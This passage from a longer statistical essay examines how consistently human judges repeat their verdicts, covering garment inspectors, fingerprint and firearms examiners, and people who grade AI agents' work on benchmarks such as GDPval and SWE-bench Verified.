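| f | 3 | 4 | −0.30 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| g | 2 | 3 | −1.00 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Lot e is the one shown above. The cases without a decision come from ties, which are common with two inspectors or four garments. The researchers chose these lots from those they observed, so the table doesn't show how often the company's inspectors disagree this badly.

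Franceschini and colleagues recommend calculating Gwet's coefficient, which corrects for chance differently from kappa, before combining the verdicts. If it is below 0.4, they advise the company to hold back the decision and re-inspect the disputed garments together, train the inspectors whose verdicts differ from the others', or bring in new ones.

With so few garments, the coefficient is a crude warning. In lot c, two inspectors disagreed about one garment out of three, and changing one verdict would have raised the coefficient from 0.33 to 1.00. The choice of coefficient also matters. Fleiss's kappa is 0.13 for lot a, lower than for lots b, c and d, even though lot a is the only one on which all six methods agree.

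A high coefficient doesn't guarantee a safe decision either. Suppose four inspectors reject only garment 3 and a fifth rejects garments 2 and 3. Gwet's coefficient is again 0.74, but four of the methods accept the lot and the two that require unanimity reject it, because the dispute determines whether the sample has one defective garment or two. In lot a the inspectors also disagreed about one garment, but they all passed the other two, so the lot was within the limit either way. The company could check whether reversing the disputed verdicts would change the decision.

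It would also be wise to choose the method before the inspection, because someone who wants to ship a lot could otherwise try several methods and pick one that accepts it. Franceschini and colleagues suggest running several methods and treating agreement among them as a sign of a robust result. When the methods conflict, inspecting the rest of the lot may be the simplest answer. In lot e, the inspectors made 15 inspections of three garments and left nine unseen. One inspector could have looked at all 12 with fewer inspections. The company prefers several opinions because many defects are matters of appearance and its inspectors have different skills.

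These lots have no reference decisions, so inspectors 4 and 5 may have been too strict with lot e, or they may have seen faults that the others missed. The inspectors also judged each lot only once, so their disagreement could come from different standards or from verdicts that would have changed on a second look.

A training test at the same company used known defects. Seven inspectors had ten minutes each for a bomber jacket, a trench coat, a windbreaker and a peacoat. Each garment had several defects, some made on purpose. The company set the pass mark at 70% of the defects, and two of the seven inspectors failed and were due for extra training. Two defects on the trench coat were the hardest to find. The score counted only the known defects each inspector found, so reporting defects that weren't there would not have lowered it.

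### From a test to ordinary production

Inspectors who know they are taking a test may look longer and more carefully than they do on a busy line. They may also expect more defects. More than half the lights in the first Sibiu study were bad, and inspectors who keep finding defects have a reason to look for more. Both effects would make inspectors seem better at catching defects than they usually are.

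The choice of lights probably had the opposite effect. Inspector 2 rejected good lights on at least 21% of looks, and a plant that threw out a fifth of its good lights would surely have noticed, so the good lights in the study were probably harder to judge than most on the line. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so the study's results are a poor estimate of production error rates. The couture verdicts are a better guide to production because they came from inspecting real lots before delivery.

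Good results may also be more likely to be published. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep poor inspection results private, and a plant whose retraining failed has less reason to publish. The Sibiu plant's poor first result was published with a nearly perfect second one, but other plants may have retrained their inspectors with much less success and published nothing.

Vendor literature sometimes cites very low agreement among solder-joint inspectors and attributes the figures to an AT&T study. These figures are not usable evidence without the original study, because readers cannot check even what counted as a match.

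## Fingerprint and firearms examiners given the same evidence twice

A study of thirty lights and three inspectors, like the one near Sibiu, can show that an inspection has problems, but not much else. Forensic scientists have run much larger studies of the same kind, one with fingerprints and one with bullets and cartridge cases. The organisers prepared the evidence, so they knew which prints came from the same finger and which bullets came from the same gun. They later gave items back to the same trained examiners, 72 for fingerprints and 105 for firearms, without saying that these were repeats.

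Examiners can call evidence inconclusive, an option most factory inspectors lack. Knowing which finger left a smudged print doesn't settle whether that verdict was right, because whether the print holds enough detail to identify the finger is a matter of judgment. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, therefore use agreement among examiners in place of a reference decision on that question.

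### Seventy-two fingerprint examiners, seven months later

A latent print is a mark that someone leaves unintentionally, for instance at a crime scene. Examiners compare it with a cleaner print taken from a known person. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners first decided whether the latent print was good enough to support an identification, good enough only to rule a finger out, or of no value. If it had any value, they then saw the known person's print and chose between identification (same finger), exclusion (different finger) and inconclusive.

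In the first test, 169 examiners judged about 100 pairs of prints each. About seven months later, 72 of them judged 25 of their earlier pairs again, without knowing that they had seen the pairs before or how they had done the first time. The software fixed the order of the pairs and did not let examiners return to an earlier decision. Nine of each examiner's 25 pairs were nonmatching and 16 were matching. The team included up to five matching pairs that the examiner had wrongly excluded, to learn whether errors recur.

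| First decision | Number retested | Same decision again |
|---|---|---|
| Latent print good enough for identification | 860 | 93% |
| Latent print good enough for exclusion only | 250 | 55% |
| Latent print of no value | 293 | 85% |
| Matching pair: identification | 265 | 89% |
| Matching pair: no conclusion | 527 | 91% |
| Matching pair: exclusion (an error) | 226 | 30% |
| Nonmatching pair: exclusion | 470 | 91% |
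| Nonmatching pair: no conclusion | 175 | 73% |

"No conclusion" here covers inconclusive comparisons, latent prints of no value, and a few identifications from prints the examiner had rated good enough only for exclusion.

The middle rating of print quality was by far the least stable. A slight change in an examiner's judgment can move a print out of the middle category in either direction, whereas the highest and lowest categories each have only one neighbour. Of the 1,403 pairs of quality ratings, only 18 changed from "no value" to "good enough for identification" or the reverse.

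Across all nonmatching pairs, the two decisions agreed 85.9% of the time, and the published counts give a kappa of 0.64. Agreement on matching pairs was about 90%, but this omits the pairs that the examiner had wrongly excluded in the first test, which were 6.3% of matching pairs. Including them in that proportion lowers agreement to about 86.5%, close to the rate for nonmatching pairs.

The study also allows a rare comparison of short and long intervals between trials. During the first test, examiners sometimes saw the same latent print twice, typically a week apart. They repeated their decision on whether it was good enough for identification 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Most of the inconsistency therefore appeared within days, so any memory of the prints after a week cannot have made examiners much more consistent.

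Nearly all the changed decisions involved a minority of the prints. In one analysis of 389 matching pairs, all the examiners in the first test had agreed on whether to make an identification for 257 pairs. Retested examiners changed their minds on only two of those. Examiners had disagreed about the other 132 pairs, and at least one retested examiner changed a decision on 44 of them.

Examiners also disagreed with each other mostly on the same prints. Among latent prints without a unanimous quality rating, examiners agreed with themselves 83.3% of the time and with each other 75.2%. By the formula used earlier for drug vials, this gap means that two examiners' probabilities of accepting the same print typically differ by about 28 percentage points, for example 64% and 36%. Different standards therefore explain some of the disagreement, but two-thirds of it would remain if every examiner had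 the same probability of accepting each print. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to forcing a continuous range of quality into a few categories.

### Which fingerprint errors came back

Wrongly identifying someone is the most feared error in this work. In the first test, five examiners made six such errors. Four of the six pairs went back to the examiners who had misjudged them, and none repeated the error. The retests produced two exclusions and two inconclusive decisions. Four retests are very few, since examiners who repeat such errors half the time would still avoid all four about 6% of the time.

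The evidence from other examiners is stronger. They compared the same six pairs 143 times and never made the wrong identification, choosing exclusion 116 times and inconclusive 27 times. A second examiner who did not know the first verdict would therefore very probably have disagreed with it.

Wrong exclusions were more common and were repeated more often. The retested examiners had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared in the first test. When they saw 226 of the wrongly excluded pairs again, they repeated the error on 68, or 30%. Another examiner would have made the same error an estimated 19% of the time. Ulery and colleagues conclude that if a second examiner checked every exclusion blind, wrong exclusions would remain in 1.7% of comparisons of matching pairs, compared with 2.7% if the first examiner did the checking months later.

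The second examiner does better because certain examiners make a disproportionate share of the wrong exclusions, and they are more likely than a randomly chosen colleague to make the same error again. The same was true of Fiona's error in the display study. Of the 158 wrong exclusions that examiners dropped on the retest, 97 became inconclusive, 14 became "no value", and only 47 became the correct identification. Examiners therefore corrected about one in five of all their original wrong exclusions.

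Laboratories may not get the full benefit of a second examination. They routinely verify identifications, but not all of them verify exclusions. The verifier also usually knows what the first examiner decided and may be more inclined to repeat it, whereas the estimates above come from examiners who worked independently.

### Difficulty as a warning sign

Examiners rated the difficulty of each comparison on a scale from "obvious" to "very difficult". Decisions that they rated as harder were less consistent:

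| Rated difficulty | Identification repeated | Identification reproduced | Exclusion repeated | Exclusion reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, easy or medium | 92% | 85% | 88% | 77% |
| Difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% | 70% | 50% |

"Reproduced" means that another examiner reached the same decision. When an examiner identifies a finger and rates the comparison difficult, the chance that a colleague would agree is therefore little better than even. A laboratory could use the difficulty rating to decide which cases need a second examiner. This would take almost no extra work, since the first examiner already knows how hard the comparison felt.

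Filtering decisions by the examiners' difficulty ratings would miss many unreliable ones. Examiners failed to repeat 8% of the identifications they had rated medium or easier, which made up the large majority of identifications. The ratings also did not predict which wrong exclusions would recur. An examiner who has misread a feature of the print may feel sure of the result and so see no reason to ask for help.

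### Bullets posted back to the examiner

A firearms examiner compares marks under a microscope to decide whether two bullets came from the same gun. According to *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, the examiner first checks that the marks are good enough to compare. The examiner then compares the class characteristics, which all guns of a certain model share, and finally the individual characteristics, which may distinguish one gun from another.

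The Ames Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, tested firearms examiners for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports 20,130 comparisons, of which 5,700 measured repeatability and 5,790 measured reproducibility. The fullest public account of the consistency results is *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), by Dorfman and Valliant, two statisticians who dispute the study's conclusions. They concentrate on bullets and report that cartridge cases gave similar results.

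Examiners who stayed to the end received six mailings over two years, each with 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. A set of bullets had two from one gun and a third from either the same gun or another of the same brand and model. The examiners returned everything, and the laboratory later sent the same sets to the same person or to someone else. At least one other mailing came between an examiner's two examinations of the same set. The invitation said the study would measure repeatability, so examiners could expect repeats but did not know which sets they were.

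Sending back the same bullets matters because bullets fired from the same gun can differ in how well they are marked. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a laboratory that bought two test sets containing bullets fired from the same guns. The reviewer judged one set well enough marked for definite conclusions and the other not. If two examiners had received one set each, their different answers could have come from the bullets. The Ames study avoided this problem by having examiners judge the same bullets.

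Examiners chose from six verdicts. Three were identification, elimination (a different gun) and unsuitable for comparison. The others were degrees of inconclusive: A leans towards identification, B doesn't lean either way, and C leans towards elimination. These are the results when examiners saw the same nonmatching bullets twice:

| First verdict | Second: elimination | Second: C | Second: B | Second: A | Second: identification | Second: unsuitable | Total |
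|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 514 | 66 | 35 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 640 |
| Inconclusive C | 53 | 284 | 109 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 480 |
| Inconclusive B | 45 | 98 | 341 | 31 | 5 | 7 | 527 |
| Inconclusive A | 27 | 42 | 37 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 158 |
| Identification | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Unsuitable | 4 | 6 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 31 |
| Total | 649 | 498 | 541 | 138 | 9 | 20 | 1,855 |

An examiner's two verdicts agreed on 1,201 of the 1,855 sets, or 64.7%. On matching sets, they agreed on 758 of 960, or 79.0%. Different examiners agreed less often, on 67.8% of comparisons for matching sets and 30.9% for nonmatching sets.

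As with fingerprints, examiners mostly did not repeat their gravest errors. They wrongly identified nonmatching bullets 19 times on the first look and repeated two of those errors (11%) on the second. They also made seven new wrong identifications, on 0.4% of the other sets. The errors were not purely random, since examiners were more likely to make a wrong identification on a set where they had made one before. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports that a limited number of examiners made most of the errors in the accuracy part of the study, which may explain some of the difference between the two rates.

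### What the inconclusive verdicts do to agreement

More than half of the 654 disagreements in the table (349) are between different kinds of inconclusive verdict. Another 246 are between an inconclusive verdict and elimination, and only seven are between identification and elimination.

It is debatable whether a change from B to C should count, so the researchers rescored the data in two ways. In one, they merged the three kinds of inconclusive into a single category. In the other, they merged A with identification and C with elimination, and left B on its own. The kappas in the last row are calculated from the table above.

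| Bullets | All six verdicts | A, B and C merged | A joins identification, C joins elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same examiner, matching sets | 79.0% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Same examiner, nonmatching sets | 64.7% | 83.6% | 71.3% |
| Different examiners, matching sets | 67.8% | 72.4% | 77.4% |
| Different examiners, nonmatching sets | 30.9% | 54.6% | 49.0% |
| Kappa, same examiner, nonmatching sets | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

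Merging categories can only raise percent agreement, because it turns some disagreements into matches and never does the reverse, but kappa can rise or fall. Merging C with elimination raises agreement by nearly seven points, but it also raises chance agreement from 28% to 46%, and kappa falls slightly.

With the inconclusive categories merged, the firearms examiners look about as consistent with themselves as the fingerprint examiners did. If "unsuitable" also counts as inconclusive, which matches the fingerprint categories more closely, their consistency is 85.0% on nonmatching sets, compared with 85.9% for the fingerprint examiners on nonmatching prints. The comparison is rough because neither set of evidence is a random sample of casework.

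On nonmatching fingerprints, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with a colleague. On nonmatching bullets, they disagreed with themselves only 36% as often (16.4% of the time, against 45.4% with a colleague), even with the inconclusives merged. Firearms examiners seem to hold fairly steady standards that differ a great deal from one person to the next.

Laboratory rules are a likely cause of this disagreement. Dorfman and Valliant note that some laboratories or examiners make eliminations only on class characteristics. The nonmatching bullets in this study came from guns of the same brand and model, so an examiner following that rule would have had little basis for eliminating any of them. That examiner would answer "inconclusive" both times and score perfectly on repeatability, but would disagree with a colleague who eliminated the same bullets on individual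 characteristics. A common rule might remove much of this disagreement without improving examiners' ability to compare bullets.

The inconclusive category also keeps the recorded error rate low. Examiners called nonmatching bullets inconclusive on 63% of first looks. The 19 wrong identifications are 1.0% of all first verdicts in the table but 2.9% of the definite ones. An examiner who called everything inconclusive would make no errors and agree perfectly with their own earlier verdicts, but would give the court no information.

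In the study, examiners who judged the same nonmatching set twice switched between inconclusive and elimination on 246 of the 1,855 sets, or 13%. Both verdicts are safe for a laboratory worried about wrong identifications. The difference can matter to a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet, because an inconclusive result leaves the gun under suspicion, while elimination may clear it.

### The dispute over chance agreement

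For each of the 105 examiners, the researchers compared the observed agreement between the first and second verdicts with the agreement expected by chance, which is p<sub>e</sub> in the kappa formula. Observed agreement was higher for the great majority of examiners, and a statistical test rejected chance as the explanation, with p-values of 0.0001 or less. The researchers concluded in their 2020 report that "examiners score high in repeatability".

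Dorfman and Valliant accept the calculation but not the conclusion drawn from it. Finding that observed agreement exceeds expected agreement shows only that kappa is above zero. They quote Cohen himself, who called it trivial to know merely that agreement exceeds chance. Trained people looking at the same objects could hardly fail to exceed it. A bathroom scale whose readings were only slightly related to a person's weight would also pass this test if used often enough.

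To explain what kappa adds, they imagine an observer who watches a light flash blue 10% of the time, red 50% and green 40%. The observer sees the colour of every flash except the 20% that are dim, and guesses those in the same proportions. Two viewings of the same series then agree about 88% of the time. If the observer guessed every flash, the two viewings would agree 42% of the time. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.79, close to the 80% of flashes whose colour the observer saw.

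For the nonmatching bullets, the totals in the table give

p<sub>e</sub> = (19 × 9 + 158 × 138 + 527 × 541 + 480 × 498 + 640 × 649 + 31 × 20) / 1,855² = 0.280

κ = (0.647 − 0.280) / (1 − 0.280) = 0.51.

This is "weak" agreement on a scale that Dorfman and Valliant take from medical research. They suggest that observed agreement below 90% or a kappa below 0.80 gives grounds for doubt in a criminal case. The fingerprint examiners' 85.9% agreement and kappa of 0.64 on nonmatching pairs would also fall short of that standard.

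Even 0.51 is generous in one respect, because it treats the 105 examiners as one person. If one examiner always says "elimination" and another always says "inconclusive", the pooled table shows perfect agreement and a kappa of 1, although neither has distinguished one set from another. The authors' own averages avoid this, because they calculated expected agreement from each examiner's own habits:

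| Same examiner, all six verdicts | Average observed agreement | Average expected agreement | Kappa from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bullets | 77.7% | 63.7% | 0.39 |
| Nonmatching bullets | 63.4% | 55.8% | 0.17 |

A kappa calculated from averages is not the same as the average examiner's kappa, but it should be a reasonable guide to it. Once an examiner's preference for certain verdicts is known, the first verdict on a particular nonmatching set does little to predict the second. Much of the pooled agreement comes from examiners favoring the same verdicts both times.

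Agreement between examiners also suggests that whether an examiner eliminated a nonmatching set depended mostly on the examiner and hardly at all on the bullets. Different examiners gave the same verdict on nonmatching bullets 30.9% of the time. If they used the six verdicts in about the same proportions as in the repeat trial, chance alone would produce 28%, and kappa would be about 0.04, or about 0.06 with the inconclusives merged.

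These low kappas partly reflect the makeup of the nonmatching table. Every set in it has the same true answer, so kappa does not measure how well examiners tell nonmatching bullets from matching ones, which is their main task. Suppose an examiner correctly eliminates 95% of nonmatching sets and calls a random 5% inconclusive. The examiner's two judgments of the same set would agree 90.5% of the time and few courts would object to the work, but kappa would be zero. The critics' kappa threshold is therefore too strict when applied to one class of evidence at a time. Their 90% threshold for observed agreement does not have this problem, and the bullet results fell short of it under every scoring method, with the highest at 85.5%.

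*Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023), a later journal article by the same authors, reports averages for bullets and cartridge cases. Repeatability was 78.3% for matching sets and 64.5% for nonmatching sets, while reproducibility was 67.3% and 36.5%. The abstract again stresses that agreement exceeds chance and does not mention the reanalysis. It calls examiners' decisions "reliable and trustworthy" in the sense that examiners seldom identify nonmatching items as matching or eliminate matching ones.

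That is a claim about accuracy, and the study supports it fairly well. The accuracy article estimates that examiners wrongly identified bullets in 0.66% of nonmatching comparisons and wrongly eliminated them in 2.87% of matching ones. These error rates do not answer the objection about repeatability, and the critics seem right that "better than chance" is far too low a bar. A defence lawyer who wants to know whether the same examiner would reach the same conclusion again can find evidence in the 64.7% figure and the table it comes from.

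With each examiner's verdicts, other researchers could check directly whether a few people cause most of the inconsistency. Dorfman and Valliant could not calculate individual kappas because the data were not available. *A call for open science in forensics* agrees with them about the consistency results and argues that refusing unrestricted access to the data is a worse failing than any weakness in the design. The 2020 report was public only briefly in 2021 before it was withdrawn, although lawyers continued to put it into evidence. If the data become available, researchers could analyse both kinds of agreement together using the method in *Combining reproducibility and repeatability studies with applications in forensic science* (Arora, Kaplan-Damary and Stern, 2023).

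### Examiners who left and evidence chosen to be hard

Of the 250 firearms examiners who first received packets, 173 reported on the first mailing and only 105 stayed long enough for the repeat analysis. Those who left may have been busier, less confident or less interested in unpaid comparisons. If the least careful examiners left first, the results overstate how well firearms examiners perform.

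Examiners who return for a second test are not necessarily the best performers. Only 72 of the 169 fingerprint examiners took part in the retest, some because their employers encouraged or required it. In the first test, these 72 had made wrong exclusions in 8.8% of their comparisons of matching pairs, compared with 6.4% for the others.

Even if all 145 missing examiners had agreed with themselves on every nonmatching set of bullets, the average for all 250 would be about 85%, still below the critics' 90%. With the inconclusives merged, the missing examiners would need to average about 95% to bring the whole group up to 90%, which is conceivable but would make them far more consistent than the examiners who stayed. Dropout could have shifted the figures by several points in either direction, but a shift of that size would not make weak repeatability strong.

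The choice of evidence probably matters more. The fingerprint team took its nonmatching pairs from searches of an FBI database covering some 580 million fingers, which turn up deceptively similar prints from different people. The firearms team also seems to have chosen guns and ammunition that made comparisons harder than usual. Casework includes more obvious matches and obvious differences, and examiners would be more consistent on those. Neither study's percentages therefore measure how often examiners change their minds in ordinary cases.

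It is uncertain how much higher the rate would be in everyday casework. Leaving out every fingerprint comparison that examiners rated difficult or very difficult would raise the repeatability of identifications only from 89% to 92%. But comparisons that examiners rate "medium" on a test full of hard pairs may be harder than those they would rate "medium" in casework, so the everyday rate may still be above 92%.

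In casework, examiners have hours or days to reconsider and can consult a colleague, and a second examiner often verifies the result. The fingerprint test allowed none of this. Examiners in both studies, like the inspectors near Sibiu, also knew they were being studied. They may have been more willing to say "inconclusive" when an error would count against them and an inconclusive would not.

The bullets may also have been easier to compare than those from real cases, which often hit something and arrive at the laboratory bent or in pieces. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) say in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* that no earlier study had measured how accurately examiners compare damaged bullets. They had 49 practising examiners make 3,156 comparisons to help fill the gap. NIST (2025), the US standards institute that ran the study with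 the research company Noblis, describes the study's aims as accuracy and reproducibility. Neither covers whether the same examiner would reach the same verdict on a damaged bullet twice.

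## People who grade the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It may produce a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a change to a piece of software, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough. Developers use these human verdicts, called labels, to work out how often an agent succeeds, so the people who give them are appraisers, like firearms examiners.

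People sometimes judge the agent's output directly. They also screen the test tasks beforehand, to remove any that are unclear or would cause correct work to be marked wrong. When human grading costs too much, developers use an automated judge, usually another language model, and compare a sample of its verdicts with human labels to see whether they can trust it. In the last two cases the final score may contain no human verdict, which makes inconsistent labels easy to overlook.

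### Professionals who compare AI work with human work

GDPval is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that the AI company OpenAI built (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on something an experienced professional had produced. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The main result is how often the experts preferred the AI's work to a human professional's.

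Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task for each model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of cases.

The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who disliked AI writing could have recognised it and marked it down every time, and that bias would have looked like good repeatability.

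To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Opposite preferences count as no agreement, and a tie paired with a preference counts as half. Agreement between the experts was 70.8%. OpenAI also trained an automated judge, based on GPT-5, whose agreement with the experts was 65.7%, about five points lower.

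Patwardhan and colleagues report no kappa, because they consider the usual versions less suitable for ordered scores like these. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, can handle them, and the published figure sets a limit on it. Two verdicts drawn at random from any mix of 0, 0.5 and 1 differ by at most 0.5 on average, so chance agreement is at least 50%. For the experts, therefore,

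κ ≤ (0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.42.

Kappa reaches this limit only if the experts prefer each side equally often and never call a tie, but they usually preferred the human's work. GPT-4o, the weakest of the OpenAI models, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If there were no ties, two graders who chose at random in those proportions would agree 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, but higher chance agreement is probably part of the reason too.

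The same problem affects the automated judge. OpenAI's four models won 12.5%, 29.1%, 35.2% and 39.0% of their comparisons, an average of 29%. A program that always preferred the human's work would therefore agree with the experts up to 71% of the time on these models, and slightly less once ties are included. The judge agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, but that figure covers all seven models, so the two are not directly comparable. The program also could not rank the models. Still, 65.7% agreement is weak evidence that the judge can tell good work from bad.

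Other experts later reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's. In 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work better. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker in the rest. The 23% doesn't justify raising GPT-5's score, because the experts reviewed only its losses and would presumably have reversed some of its wins too. They also knew the first grader's verdict, because the option for reversing it was worded as a disagreement with that grader. Knowing the verdict may have made them less likely to reverse it, as may happen when a fingerprint verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion.

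### Maintainers who rejected code already in use

Software tests can replace human graders for some kinds of work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and the task counts as solved if the patch passes every test in a set the agent hasn't seen. In an actual project, a maintainer (a developer responsible for the code) would also read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the project.

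In 2026, researchers asked four active maintainers to make that decision for 296 patches written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the patches covered 95 of its 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and the researchers counted those that failed as rejected.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted 32 of the 47 (about 68%), so nearly a third of the merged patches failed their second review.

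The researchers treated this 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divided every model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The researchers concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

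The study's published margins of error don't account for the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 patches, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the model with a raw score of 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%. Some gap between tests and maintainers would remain at either end of the interval, but its exact size is uncertain.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones, and never accept a patch they should reject. But some of the rejections of human patches may have been correct. Project standards can change over the years, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on. Many of the rejected patches also seem to have been close calls, like the borderline parts in the factory studies. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the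 way to being acceptable, and they rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there.

The acceptance rate doesn't measure how consistent the maintainers were either. If every human patch had a 68% chance of acceptance on each review, a maintainer who reviewed one twice would repeat the verdict only 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²), and the rejections would be mostly noise. The acceptance rate would also be 68% if maintainers always accepted the same 32 patches and always rejected the other 15. They would then repeat every verdict, and the rejections would reflect a stable standard that differs from the one the projects originally applied.

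Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the experiment can't distinguish between these cases. Asking the same people to review the 47 human patches again some months later would have helped a lot.

### Three labels that agreed on a flawed task

People had to decide whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified were fair, even though the tests themselves don't vary from one run to the next as a maintainer's judgment might. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. The most severe of the three ratings counted, so a 2 or 3 from any one developer was enough to discard the task.

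The rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule would probably discard some good tasks, but preferred that to keeping bad ones.

The announcement gives no agreement statistic, and readers can't calculate one from its percentages. The 61% figure fits three developers who always agreed about the tests and each objected to 61% of the tasks. It also fits developers who each objected to only 27%, if their ratings were independent and every task had the same chance of an objection, because 1 − 0.73³ is about 61%. But OpenAI published the individual labels, so other researchers can calculate how well the developers agreed.

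In February 2026, the company published an audit of the benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one particular way of writing the solution | 49 | 35.5% |
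| Tests check for features the description never mentions | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

In one task from the pylint project, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentioned that name, so an agent could fix the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions cause that kind of failure, so flawed tasks were bound to be more common among these 138 than among the other 362. The figure would therefore overstate the error rate for the whole benchmark, much as the car manual's borderline parts overstate inspectors' errors.

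If none of the other 362 tasks were flawed, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since a model can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI suspects that the model had seen information about the real solutions during training.

The maintainers' experiment suggests that unfair tests may do less damage than the audit implies. The maintainers reviewed 31 AI patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. The two results are compatible, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be bad. The 27 tasks were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% interval for one in 27 would reach 19%.

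All 82 flawed tasks had passed the 2024 screening, which means all three developers had judged each one acceptable. Since one objection was enough to discard a task, the screening should have caught nearly all the flawed ones if the developers' misses were independent. Even if every task discarded in 2024 was truly flawed, we would expect 82 flawed tasks to pass only if each developer overlooked about 40% of the flaws or considered them minor. If some of the discarded tasks were sound, that share would have to be even higher.

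It seems more likely that the developers tended to overlook the same flaws. A required function name may look natural to someone who knows how the project solved the problem. In a later audit of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI similarly explains that developers write such tests to check one specific change, not to recognise every correct solution.

Adding a fourth developer with the same habits would not have helped much. OpenAI found the flaws by starting with the tasks that a capable model kept failing, which gave the reviewers a reason to recheck those tests. A factory does something similar when it opens a vial that keeps getting surprising verdicts.

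### The same grader, the same output, twice

None of these three projects reports how often graders repeated their own verdicts, and studies that measure this for the work of AI agents seem rare. Researchers who label text have studied the question for longer. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a paper on how inconsistently language models judge text, cites two works on it by Abercrombie and colleagues. One examines how stable people's hate-speech labels are over time and whether working in a second language affects them. The other uses annotators' agreement with themselves to separate the reasons labels vary.

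Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, measured how consistently people score the same answer from an agent. The agent, ChatInvent, helps chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts scored its answers to 30 questions for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the agent stayed within its intended role. Five of the questions appeared twice, which gives 100 pairs of scores from the same person on the same answer.

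When a question appeared twice, the experts gave the same score both times in 82% of cases. Their weighted kappa was 0.69 with themselves and 0.59 with each other. The small gap suggests that much of the disagreement between experts was inconsistency that a single expert also shows. But the 0.69 comes from five questions and the 0.59 from 30, so one or two unusually easy or hard questions could have created the gap or hidden a larger one. The researchers also don't mention a waiting period before a question was repeated, and some experts may have remembered their earlier scores.

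*From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of repeat ratings, though its clinicians rated the urgency of patients' home readings, such as blood pressure and weight, rather than an agent's work. Their majority ratings served as the reference for an AI agent doing the same job. Six clinicians each rated 20 of their own cases again. They chose the same one of four urgency levels 75.8% of the time, while different clinicians agreed 59.7% of the time.

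Clinicians therefore disagreed with themselves in 24% of cases and with each other in 40%. If the repeated cases were typical, having every clinician apply the same standard would still leave about 60% of the disagreement between them. For the disputed fingerprints, the share was about two-thirds.

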